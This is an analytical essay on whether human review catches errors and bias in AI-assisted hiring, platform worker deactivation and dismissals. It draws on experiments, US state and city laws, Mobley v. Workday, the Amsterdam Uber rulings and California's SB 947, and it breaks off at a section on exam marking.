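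Interviewing only the highest-ranked applicants can catch the software's wrongful selections but not its wrongful rejections, however thorough the interviews are. Suppose that 500 people apply, 50 of them are well suited to the job, and the software's top 50 includes 30 of those. A recruiter with perfect judgement who interviews the top 50 will turn down the 20 who are unsuitable, but will never see the other 20 suitable applicants, who are among the 450 ranked lower.

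The recruiter also has no reason to suspect a problem, because 30 good candidates are more than enough for one job. The 20 people lose their chance at the job, though the employer is barely affected. If most of those 20 are over 50, the employer may be discriminating by age without anyone in the company noticing.

Checking only the refusals, as California requires of health insurers, saves much less work here. An insurer's software may approve most claims, but this employer's software rejects 450 of 500 applicants. At a minute each, checking the rejected applications takes seven and a half hours, while reading all 500 takes a little over eight. A random sample of 50 rejected applications would contain about two of the 20 suitable people. The 50 applications just below the cut-off would probably contain more if the ranking is reasonably good, but they would not include an applicant whose CV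 the software badly misread and put near the bottom. Some of those misread applications are easy to identify, and a person should read them. One Workday tool, for example, grades the match between applicant and job as strong, good, fair or low, and labels some applications "unable to score", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025).

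It is unclear how many employers do any of this. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a survey in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review, and infer that most employers combine people and AI. But some of the human reviewers may approve the AI's recommendations without properly checking them.

### An AI that prefers one race

Wilson and colleagues, mostly at the University of Washington, tested what happens when a person reviews every file with help from a biased AI. They recruited 575 people in the United States through a website for paid research participants, and 528 provided usable data. Each participant screened applicants for up to four jobs from a set of 16 occupations. Eight had high pay and status, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, and eight had low pay and status, such as housekeeper and usher.

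For each job, the participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two applicants were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. A separate panel had rated these four applicants' work histories as about equally good. The fifth was plainly unqualified, to check whether participants were paying attention. All the applicants had men's names, and their names and memberships of student and heritage associations indicated their race.

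Participants screened applicants for the first job without AI advice. For the other jobs, a simulated AI recommended some of the applicants. It was neutral for one job, recommending one White and one non-White applicant. It had a moderate racial preference for another job and a severe one for a third, where it recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. The moderate preference copied the behaviour of three real language models, which had favoured White applicants when the researchers asked them to rank CVs. Other participants saw the same preference reversed.

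Participants had to choose three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant had to pick two from one group and one from the other. The table gives the estimated probability that a participant favoured the White applicants.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favouring White applicants | 75% | 70% |
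| Moderately favouring non-White applicants | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favouring White applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Severely favouring non-White applicants | 9% | 14% |

Without an AI, or with a neutral one, participants showed no significant racial preference. With a biased AI, they mostly favoured whichever group it favoured. When the bias was moderate, they favoured White applicants at a rate that did not differ significantly from the AI's. Even when the bias was severe, they went against it only 9% to 15% of the time.

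The widely quoted figure of 90% means that participants chose two White applicants and one non-White applicant in 90% of cases, not that 90% of the people chosen were White. With no AI, an applicant of either group had about a 75% chance of an interview, since participants chose three of the four. When the AI severely favoured White applicants for high-status jobs, the 90% figure implies that a White applicant's chance rose to about 95% and a non-White applicant's fell to about 55%. This is still a large effect, since the non-White rate is 58% of the White rate, far below the 80% in Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example.

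The design made it easy to follow the AI, because the four serious applicants were about equally good and a participant who used the AI to break the tie gave up nothing in quality. The severely biased AI also recommended two people from the same group, so anyone who accepted both had already favoured that group, whoever they chose third. The experiment therefore shows that people pass on an AI's bias when candidates are close, but not that they would reject a clearly better applicant because the AI did. Still, close calls are common in recruitment, and bias has much of its effect in them.

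The participants were not all recruiters, and they had no stake in whom they chose. Asked about their experience of hiring or managing, 39% said "a small amount", the most common answer. Hiring experience made no detectable difference to people's choices, but that is weak evidence about professionals who screen applications every day. The researchers excluded about 15% of the original 2,300 trials because the participant chose the unqualified applicant, and another 429 because of a mistake in how often the AI had recommended each group, leaving 1,526.

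Reviewers may be influenced by a biased AI even when they consider its recommendations unimportant. Among participants who said the recommendations had not been important to them, choices shifted by only about 4 percentage points on average when the AI severely favoured applicants who fitted a racial stereotype, but by 49 points when it severely favoured applicants who did not. These participants could apparently discount a familiar bias but not an unfamiliar one, although this came from an exploratory analysis that other researchers have yet to repeat.

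### A test before the screening

Half the participants took an implicit-association test before screening applicants. This kind of test measures how quickly people pair categories, in this case racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use it in unconscious-bias training. Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first could increase the selection of applicants who do not fit the stereotype by 13%.

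The 13% figure is only a trend. Across all the data, the order of the tasks significantly changed how participants treated high-status and low-status jobs, but no single difference between particular groups was significant. The effect also varied by race. Participants who took the test first chose Black and Hispanic applicants more often for high-status jobs, while their selection of Asian applicants for low-status jobs fell by about 13%.

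The significant result also concerned the job's status, not the AI's bias. Taking the test may have made people less inclined to stereotype in general without making them better at resisting a biased recommendation. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices. An employer could reasonably try such a test, since it takes about five minutes, but should not rely on it to protect against biased software.

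### Experiments with professionals

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports a similar experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. About 1,400 personnel and bank professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices, though their own prejudices still had some influence. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

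The result is consistent with the American one and removes the most obvious objection to it. It is also unsurprising, because a recruiter examines one application at a time, and a single rejection of a qualified woman looks much like a single rejection of a qualified man. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares rejection rates for many women and many men. A reviewer who examines each case carefully may therefore catch a misread qualification and still miss a preference for men.

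Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) examines how the quality of an AI affects the accuracy of recruiters who use it. He had 181 professional recruiters each assess 44 CVs with the help of an AI, and varied how good the AI was. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the CVs, accepted its recommendations more automatically, and judged the applicants less accurately than recruiters with the worse one. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

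As an AI makes fewer errors, reviewers can therefore catch a smaller share of them even if, unlike in the face-recognition experiment, the remaining errors are no harder to spot. Dell'Acqua's recruiters did worse because they looked less carefully. An employer that buys more accurate software may get less improvement than the vendor's figures suggest, or none. The experiment suggests checking how recruiters perform after each upgrade. It does not show that employers should buy less accurate software, since a recruiter who never reviews anything would still do better with more accurate software.

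### When deference makes hiring fairer

Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, found a case in which AI scores reduced discrimination. Between November 2021 and February 2022, they advertised a real web developer job, and an AI recruitment tool scored the applicants' interview answers. Evaluators from the technology industry then assessed the applications. The researchers randomly varied whether the evaluators saw the AI's scores and whether they saw names that revealed the applicants' gender.

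Evaluators rated women substantially lower than men when they saw applicants' names but no AI scores. The gap disappeared when they saw neither names nor scores, and also when they saw both, so the scores counteracted the evaluators' bias.

A simple model explains why deference had opposite effects in the two studies. Let *h* be the gap between the ratings of men and women when people judge alone, *a* the gap in the AI's scores, and *d* the weight that people give the AI, from 0 to 1. The gap after review is then

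(1 − *d*)*h* + *d·a*

Giving more weight to the AI makes hiring fairer when the AI is less biased than the people using it, and less fair when it is more biased. If evaluators rate men 6 points higher and the AI rates them 1 point higher, giving the AI half the weight reduces the gap from 6 points to 3.5. If the evaluators have no bias and the AI's gap is 6 points, the same weighting creates a gap of 3 points. The American participants were close to neutral without the AI, so a biased AI could only make their decisions less fair, while Avery's evaluators had an existing bias that the AI could reduce.

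The model is probably incomplete. The evaluators may have guessed at ability from an applicant's gender, and the score may have replaced that poor guess with better information. This would explain how the gap could close completely without the evaluators fully following the AI. In either case, people who can override the software can also reintroduce their own prejudices, as some of the European professionals did with the fair AI.

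Real recruiters may be more biased than the University of Washington's participants. In an American field experiment that Wilson and colleagues cite, CVs with White-sounding names received 50% more calls from employers than those with Black-sounding names. Washington participants who read CVs listing Black and Asian student associations may have guessed what the researchers were studying and chosen more evenly than they would at work. If so, the Washington experiment overstates how much fairness an employer would lose by using a moderately biased AI.

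Avery and colleagues estimate that the tool would have to be substantially biased against women to put fewer of them among the best-rated applicants than recruitment without AI does. Overall, AI increased women's representation at the 90th percentile of ratings by 160%. Only part of this increase came from the evaluators. The applicant pool also changed, because more women and fewer men completed their applications when they learned that an AI would assess them.

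Hiding applicants' names closed the gap in ratings as well as the AI did, which weakens the case for the AI. An employer can hide names without buying anything, although the interviewer will usually learn the applicant's gender later. Closing the gap also does not prove that the ratings were right, because software that scored everyone at random would treat men and women equally too.

### New York City: when is a tool important enough?

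American rules on AI in hiring come mainly from cities and states. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an employer to have an independent auditor test a screening tool for bias within the year before using it. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races or gives them high scores. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The law does not require anyone to test how recruiters use the tool's results.

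The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. Under the city's narrow definition, a tool qualifies if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people. An employer doesn't need an audit if its recruiters weigh the score equally with several other factors.

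Human review therefore works as an exemption from the law. The evidence above suggests that this exemption is too broad, because people who called the AI's advice unimportant still followed it in some conditions. An employer might sincerely describe the score as a minor factor even though it determines most close decisions. Employers also judge for themselves how much the score matters, and they do not have to report that judgement to anyone.

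Few employers appear to think that the law applies to them. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Some of the other employers may have ignored the law, but others may not have used such tools or may have decided that theirs fell below the threshold. An outsider cannot tell these groups apart.

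Enforcement has been weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible. The agency had found one problem among 32 companies, where the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential ones.

### Illinois and Colorado

Illinois has a simpler rule than New York. Since 1 January 2026, employers in Illinois must give notice when they use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. They must not use AI in a way that results in discrimination against a protected group, or use postcodes as a stand-in for such a group. The rule applies even if a recruiter makes the final decision, so it avoids New York's difficulty. But it gives rejected applicants no right to have a person reconsider their application. Notice may help applicants bring a complaint, but they cannot tell from a statement that the company uses AI whether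 it had any part in their rejection.

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI that was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. The state replaced it before it took effect, according to Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*. Governor Jared Polis signed the narrower replacement on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

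The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies when software "materially influences" an important decision, including one about a job. The software's output must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people, and must be more than a trivial factor, but it need not be the main one. Giving a recruiter's opinion the same weight as the score therefore does not exempt a Colorado employer from the law, though it can exempt a New York employer from the law there.

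An employer must tell applicants about the software beforehand, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the software materially influenced a rejection, the employer has 30 days to describe the software's role in plain language and explain the applicant's rights. The applicant can then have wrong personal data corrected and ask for "meaningful human review" of the decision. This review happens on appeal, whereas the EU's AI Act will also require oversight while hiring software is in use.

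Colorado's definition of meaningful review is unusually concrete. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision and training for the task. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence available, which in hiring would include the application itself, and know the software's purpose, its limits and the main factors that produced the output. Finally, the reviewer must "not default to the system output". This last condition is harder to check than the first few, which are easy to document, because, as under the GDPR, a high rate of agreement with the software does not show that a reviewer was careless.

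The right is seriously limited because the employer has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the law does not define. If 50 of the 450 rejected applicants in the earlier example asked for review and each review took 15 minutes, the reviews would take twelve and a half hours. Some employers will call that unreasonable for one vacancy. Applicants may also learn of the right after somebody else has started the job, when reconsideration can at most improve their chances next time.

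The law does not cover tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review, provided they produce no score, ranking or similar inference that materially influences the decision. Relins and Birks's objection to such exemptions applies here too, because a summary can leave out an applicant's best qualification.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and normally must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation. Legislators expected enforcement to require an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee and set aside $46,190. With that budget, the attorney general is unlikely to examine many employers' reviewers. Rejected applicants cannot sue under the new law, but they can still sue under Colorado's existing law against discrimination. The court must then divide the fault between the employer and the company that developed the software, and neither can use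 a contract to pass its share to the other.

### Mobley v. Workday

A federal lawsuit in California will test how far a software company can defend itself by pointing to its customers' recruiters. Derek Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools, and that all of them rejected him. Some rejected him within hours, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). He and other applicants allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability.

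A rejection within hours suggests that nobody read the application, but it does not show that an AI rejected it. Without using AI, an employer can set up an application form to automatically reject everyone who lacks a required licence.

Workday denies discriminating. It told The Spokesman-Review that its tools "don't make hiring decisions", that its customers keep full control, and that human oversight is central to the design. Judge Rita Lin did not accept this as a reason to dismiss the case in 2024. She rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency, since nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that she held it could be an agent of the employers, because they had plausibly delegated the work of rejecting or advancing candidates to it. Otherwise, applicants could sue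 only the employers, whose recruiters may not know how the software works. Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, and the remaining claims rest on disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than others whether or not anyone intended it.

In May 2025 the judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over to be notified of the age claim and join it. Workday argued that it recommends nobody, apparently on the grounds that its software cannot reject an applicant without some participation by the employer. The judge answered that the age claim concerns software that participates in decisions, which is broader than automatic rejection. In her view, the applicants shared the alleged injury of competing "on unequal footing", however much weight particular employers gave the software's output. The EU Court of Justice reasoned similarly in the SCHUFA case, but only for scores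 that the customer relies on heavily.

The 2025 ruling applied a low threshold. At that stage a judge mainly considers whether the allegations are plausible, and the only consequence is that people receive notice. More than 15,000 people have since joined the case. In June 2026 Judge Lin also let most of the claims under California law proceed. As Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains, she reasoned that an agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination even if the employer that hired it would not be. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates against anyone.

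In November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse a class action on the other claims, which could cover millions of people. Workday now cites human review as a reason not to group the claims. According to Infobae, it argues that each customer configures and uses the tools differently, that employers make their own decisions, and that nobody has shown that the tools assessed most of the applications. It also says most customers never used the tool that compares an applicant's skills with the job, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi*. If the judge breaks up the age group, its members can still sue, but only individually.

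This argument is stronger than the earlier one. Suppose that the software gives a good grade to 60% of applicants under 40 and 45% of older applicants. That gap carries over in full to the decisions of a company whose recruiters open only the files with good grades, but it may have no effect at a company whose recruiters read every file before they see a grade. Applicants to the two companies would then have different cases, even though the software treated them alike. The applicants can partly answer this by citing the experiments, in which reviewers who looked at every file still largely reproduced the AI's preference. But those experiments tested race and gender, with simulated AI, and cannot establish what Workday's customers did.

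Workday has also argued that the federal law on age discrimination does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken that view, but the court hearing this case rejected it in 2017, according to HR Dive. Private lawsuits now matter more because President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes. But experts told Reuters that such suits are rare, possibly because many applicants do not know that software screened them.

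Judge Lin has scheduled a hearing on the class action for March 2027. The most useful evidence about human review would be records from Workday's customers showing which applications their recruiters opened and whether the recruiters had seen the software's grade first. If recruiters at most companies rarely opened applications with low grades, the differences between employers that Workday describes would matter much less.

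## Dismissal by algorithm: drivers in Amsterdam and California's law of 2026

Careful review is more valuable for dismissals than in recruitment, because a dismissed worker loses an income rather than a chance at a job. It is also easier to do, because dismissals are much rarer than rejections and the employer usually has months of records about the worker and can ask for an explanation. In cases brought by Uber drivers, the Amsterdam courts have examined what such a review has to involve. California has addressed the same question in a law that takes effect in July 2027.

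### Four closed accounts

Uber drivers find passengers through the company's app, so they cannot work for Uber once it closes, or "deactivates", their accounts. Uber told four drivers, three based in the UK and one in Portugal, that it had closed their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. Only one of the messages described what the driver had supposedly done. The four sued in Amsterdam, arguing that software had dismissed them without meaningful human involvement, which Article 22 of the GDPR forbids.

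Uber replied that the software only flagged possible fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a program applied dozens of rules to detect it, and two members of a risk team then made the decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's information. Both had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. In March 2021 the District Court accepted Uber's explanation and held that people had been meaningfully involved.

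Requiring two reviewers to agree can be a strong safeguard, but judging its strength requires evidence of what the reviewers do. If each independently recognised 40% of the false alarms, and one doubt was enough to save an account, together they would stop 64%. If the second reviewer always followed the first, they would stop only 40%, and if neither examined the case, they would stop none.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the decision for three of the four drivers. It found that Uber's reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Turner, 2023). The court issued two other judgments the same day in cases about access to data, one against Uber and one against Ola, another ride-hailing company. The Ola drivers wanted to know about their fraud scores and earnings profiles and how the company allocated rides, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

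### What Uber could not show

The court did not find that the reviewers had misread the files. It found that Uber had not shown what they did with them. Uber did not explain how the reviewers had influenced the outcome or, as TaxiPoint reports, what qualifications and knowledge they had. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. It also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team, based in Kraków, had spoken to a driver after a first warning and only then decided whether to close the account, according to WageIndicator. (WageIndicator's summary ends by stating that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention, which contradicts the other accounts of the ruling.)

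The fourth driver lost because Uber had held an interview before closing the account. Nobody disputed that the interview took place, and the court considered it enough to make real human intervention plausible. An interview is better evidence than a signature because it can give the reviewer information that the software lacks and the driver can confirm that it happened, though the reviewer can still have made the decision beforehand.

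The Court of Appeal expected Uber to demonstrate the review rather than leave the drivers to disprove it, which is reasonable because the company has the records. The most useful figure would be how many flagged drivers the reviewers cleared. If 5% of fraud flags were false and reviewers caught 40% of those, they would clear about 20 in every 1,000 flagged drivers. If they cleared none, either the software almost never made a mistake or the review was not working.

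The court refused the fourth driver's request for information about the software's logic because a person had genuinely reviewed the decision. It held that the GDPR's right to this information covers only solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, finds that reading understandable but too narrow, because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. Austria's data-protection authority had granted such a request in 2020. The AI Act's right to an explanation, which legislators added after the ruling, covers some of these cases.

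For the other three drivers, Uber had to disclose the factors behind the decisions and how much weight they carried overall. The court ruled that trade secrets did not justify withholding everything. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not complied in the cases of two drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

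### When software acts first

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over deactivations between 2018 and 2022 in which it found no human involvement. The original complaint went to the French regulator, CNIL, whose *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that software temporarily blocked drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low customer ratings.

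Uber is appealing the fine. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says its fraud suspensions were usually brief, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number excludes fraud suspensions and other years.

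Letting software suspend an account before a person reads the file can stop fraud sooner if the driver really is cheating passengers, and a wrongful block does little harm if a person lifts it within an hour. But if the review takes two weeks, an honest driver loses two weeks' income even if the reviewer decides correctly. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, rejected the whole practice, saying that a person should have looked first. In draft guidance from 2025, the authority also says that reviewers must have real power to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

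Advance review is not practical for everything an app decides, because nobody could check each ride offer before it reached a driver. The Court of Appeal also counted some ride assignments and price calculations as automated decisions, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*. According to a collective claim described in Rechtspraak.nl's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, Uber breaks Article 22 whenever its software sets a driver's pay or allocates a ride. If the claim succeeds, Uber would have to find a legal exception that allows review afterwards, or change how it sets pay and allocates rides.

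### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024 for people who work through apps. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. This is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR, which has exceptions. The Directive would prohibit the automatic suspensions that the Dutch authority punished, however brief.

The platform must give written reasons by the day such a decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. Workers can also get an explanation of decisions that software merely supported, so a driver in the fourth plaintiff's position would no longer lose that right because a person took part in the decision. These rules protect self-employed people as well as employees. This matters to Uber drivers because the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in January 2026 that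 they were independent contractors (Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri, 2026, *The EU Platform Work Directive*).

The EU's Platform Work Directive requires that the people who oversee the software have the competence, training and authority to override it, and bars the platform from dismissing or disciplining them for doing so. Few other rules on human review protect the reviewer. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives. But the Directive sets no minimum time per case, so the question raised in Amsterdam, what the reviewer actually did, will come up again.

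Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. Germany was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). *From gig to guarantee*, an undated article by the law firm CMS, says that Hungary had taken no steps. A directive does not impose duties on private companies until a state turns it into national law, so a driver in a country that missed the date would still have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

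### California's SB 947, step by step

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. It covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace a person's judgement. The National Law Review notes that this could include attendance, productivity and customer-rating tools. What an employer must do when it disciplines or dismisses someone depends on how much it relies on the output:

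| Reliance on the software's output | Employer's duty |
|---|---|
| Sole | The employer may not decide this way |
| Primary | A person must corroborate the decision, and the worker must receive notice |
| Less than primary | No corroboration or notice |

To corroborate a decision, a person must use the data behind the output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information". Such information can include personnel files, supervisors' evaluations, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews. If the person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

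The worker learns about the software from a separate plain-language notice, which the employer must provide when it announces the decision. The notice must say that the employer relied primarily on the software and that a person reviewed and corroborated the output. It must also name a contact and say that the employer may not retaliate against workers who use their rights. On request, the employer must describe the worker's data that the software used. A California Legislature analysis shows that an earlier draft would have given workers a copy of the most recent 12 months of that data. A description is less useful for finding a mistake, since the employer chooses what to describe.

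### An absence that was protected leave

Suppose a warehouse uses software to recommend dismissing anyone with more than six absences in 90 days. One worker has seven, but five of them were approved leave to care for a seriously ill parent, which California law protects. The approvals are in the personnel file, but the software reads only the clock-in records.

A manager who acts on the recommendation alone breaks the law. If the manager asks a colleague to corroborate it, the result depends on which records the colleague checks. A colleague who opens the personnel file will find the approved leave and conclude that the output is misleading, so the employer cannot use it. But if the colleague checks only the clock-in records, which are correct but do not show why the worker was away, they will count seven absences and confirm the recommendation.

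The second check may well satisfy SB 947, because the law lets the person use either the data behind the output or other information. A worker's lawyer could answer that data cannot corroborate a conclusion drawn from it, but the bill's history makes that argument harder. When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill, his office's *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* promised "independent verification". A summer draft still required an "independent investigation", according to the California Hospital Association's *SB 947 (McNerney, D-Stockton)*. An employer could argue that legislators deliberately dropped the independence requirement.

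If the software flags 200 workers a year and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each personnel file, the checks take only about 33 hours a year. If 30 of those workers were on protected leave, the reviewer could catch nearly all 30 errors by opening the files, but none by re-counting the absences, however carefully.

If the mistake isn't caught before the notice goes out, the worker can still ask about the data, see that the tool counted seven absences and recognise five of them as leave. By then the employer has already announced the dismissal. In this example, asking the worker one question beforehand would have revealed the mistake, but SB 947 does not require anyone to do so. The Amsterdam court, by contrast, gave more weight to a prior conversation with the worker than to anything else Uber said about its reviewers.

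### Looking only for support

Because the law calls for corroboration, even a reviewer who opens the whole file may search it for evidence in favour of the decision. Most personnel files contain something unfavourable, such as a late arrival or a lukewarm evaluation, even when the software was wrong about the worker.

Suppose that 20 of 100 recommendations to dismiss are wrong, and that the reviewer finds some supporting evidence in 90% of the justified cases and 60% of the unjustified ones. The employer then dismisses 72 people rightly and 12 wrongly. Review prevents eight of the 20 wrongful dismissals, a catch rate of 40%. But eight people whose dismissal would have been justified also keep their jobs, so the total number of errors is still 20. Most people would still consider this an improvement, because wrongly dismissing someone usually does more harm than keeping someone who should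 have been dismissed.

Reviewers would probably do better if they looked for reasons the software might be wrong, because they would start with leave records, equipment faults and the worker's own explanation. SB 947 forbids employers to use an output that the reviewer finds incomplete or misleading, but it does not require the reviewer to look for what is missing. Employers could add that duty to their own procedures by asking reviewers to write down the strongest evidence against dismissal before giving a conclusion.

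### What "primarily relies" means

The law does not define "primarily relies", so an employer might say that a manager made the decision and treated the score as one factor among several. The employer would then owe neither corroboration nor notice. New York City's hiring law has a similar weakness, and the hiring experiments suggest that a manager may say this in good faith and be mistaken.

SB 947 deals with the problem better than New York's law does, because it shifts the burden of proof to the employer. Once somebody shows that the employer used such a tool for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the tool or that it followed the rules. Either defence will be difficult without records from the time. But a worker first has to discover that the employer used a tool, and an employer that thinks its reliance was minor will not send the notice.

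It is also unclear what counts as sole reliance. If one click by a manager is enough to avoid it, the ban will apply only to employers who let software dismiss people with nobody involved. If California's courts reasoned as the Amsterdam court did, they would not count a purely symbolic click as a human decision. The difference is small for a worker whose case nobody corroborated, since the employer would break the law on either reading.

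### Who can enforce the law, and who is left out

Workers cannot sue for lost wages or emotional distress under SB 947. The state's labor commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Employees may also be able to claim penalties on the state's behalf under California's Private Attorneys General Act. A second article in the National Law Review calls the law groundbreaking but its enforcement too weak. It compares SB 947 with a federal bill that would let workers claim their actual losses or up to $20,000 per violation, though that bill is unlikely to advance.

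The penalty is small as compensation, but it may still deter employers. At $50 an hour, ten minutes with a personnel file costs about $8, so skipping it saves money only if the chance of paying the $500 is below about 1.7%. To deter violations, the state would have to catch roughly one in 60, which is a lot to expect when many workers will not know that software was involved. Workers may have better claims under other laws. The warehouse worker, for example, could sue for lost wages under the law that protects family leave, and the notice given under SB 947 might provide the evidence.

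The law exempts gig workers, so it does not protect a Californian driver in the same position as the Amsterdam plaintiffs. It also exempts workers covered by a union agreement that clearly waives the new rules, sets out pay and conditions, and protects against algorithmic discrimination.

A broader bill, SB 7, passed both houses in 2025. It covered independent contractors and would have required employers to tell job applicants if they used such software in hiring. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, one version would have barred employers from relying primarily on software to discipline, dismiss or deactivate workers, and from using tools that predict workers' behaviour or infer sensitive information about them. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that its notice requirements applied to businesses using even innocuous tools. SB 947 leaves out hiring and gig work and now requires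 notice only after a decision that relied primarily on software.

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947 (California Legislature analysis, 2026). McNerney presents it as a way to prevent abuses as employers adopt AI to raise productivity and cut costs. Among employer groups, the California Hospital Association opposed it through a coalition. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) warns of significant new obligations on top of existing regulations.

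For an employer that already reads the file before dismissing someone, the extra work is mostly the notice and the record-keeping. Employers have a stronger objection, which is that California asks less of them in other dismissals. An employer there can normally dismiss a worker without giving any reason, as long as the real reason is not illegal. A manager may therefore act on an uncorroborated hunch, but must corroborate a score based on a year of data. Some employers might respond by using less software, which would not help workers if managers' hunches are less accurate or more prejudiced than the software. Legislators may still have good reason to treat software differently, because one badly designed rule can affect every worker in a company.

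### A stricter definition in the privacy rules

SB 947 does not replace the regulations on automated decisions that the California Privacy Protection Agency completed in 2025. Businesses covered by the state's privacy law must comply with those regulations by January 2027. They apply to important decisions, including dismissals, that software makes without human involvement. A business must tell people beforehand, explain the software's logic on request, and let them either opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

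Under the agency's definition of human involvement, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision. The reviewer must also analyse the output together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. Colorado defines meaningful review similarly, but uses the definition to describe what an applicant receives on appeal. California's regulations do not apply to a decision if the reviewer meets the definition.

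The second part is stricter than corroboration under SB 947, where a reviewer may use the data behind the output *or* other information. The colleague's re-count of the warehouse worker's absences might satisfy SB 947, but it would not count as human involvement under the privacy regulations because it ignored the leave approvals. The dismissal would then be an automated decision, and the worker could opt out beforehand or appeal afterwards. A company that wants one procedure for both laws should therefore have its reviewers read the personnel file every time.

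The privacy regulations also cover independent contractors. If a large platform's software closes a Californian driver's account with no real human involvement, the driver has rights under those regulations but not under SB 947.

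## Marking examinations in England, Texas and Massachusetts

An essay mark is harder to check than a recommendation to dismiss an employee. A manager can often check the recommendation against the personnel file, but two trained examiners can give the same essay different marks without either having made a mistake. England does not let AI alone decide a mark in its main school exams. Texas uses software to score every written answer in its state tests and sends about a quarter of them to people as well. Massachusetts also uses AI to score essays, and in 2025 it corrected about 1,400 scores after a teacher noticed a problem.

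### England's rule

Ofqual, England's exams regulator, oversees GCSEs, which most students take at 16, and A levels, which many take at 18. Its rules define an assessor as a person, so an exam board may not let AI alone determine a student's mark. Ofqual stated this in a 2024 policy, and *Principles of AI use in marking*, an Ofqual working paper by Joanna Williamson from January 2026, examines the reasons. Williamson adds that using AI as the primary marker would also break the rules, so an English exam board could not copy the Texas system.

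The rule does not give students a second marker, and one normally reads a script only if the exam board selects it for an extra check or someone queries the result. Boards train their markers on a shared mark scheme and monitor their marks statistically, but most marks still depend on one reader. AI marking should therefore be compared with a single human marker's work, not with perfect marking.

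### How often two markers agree

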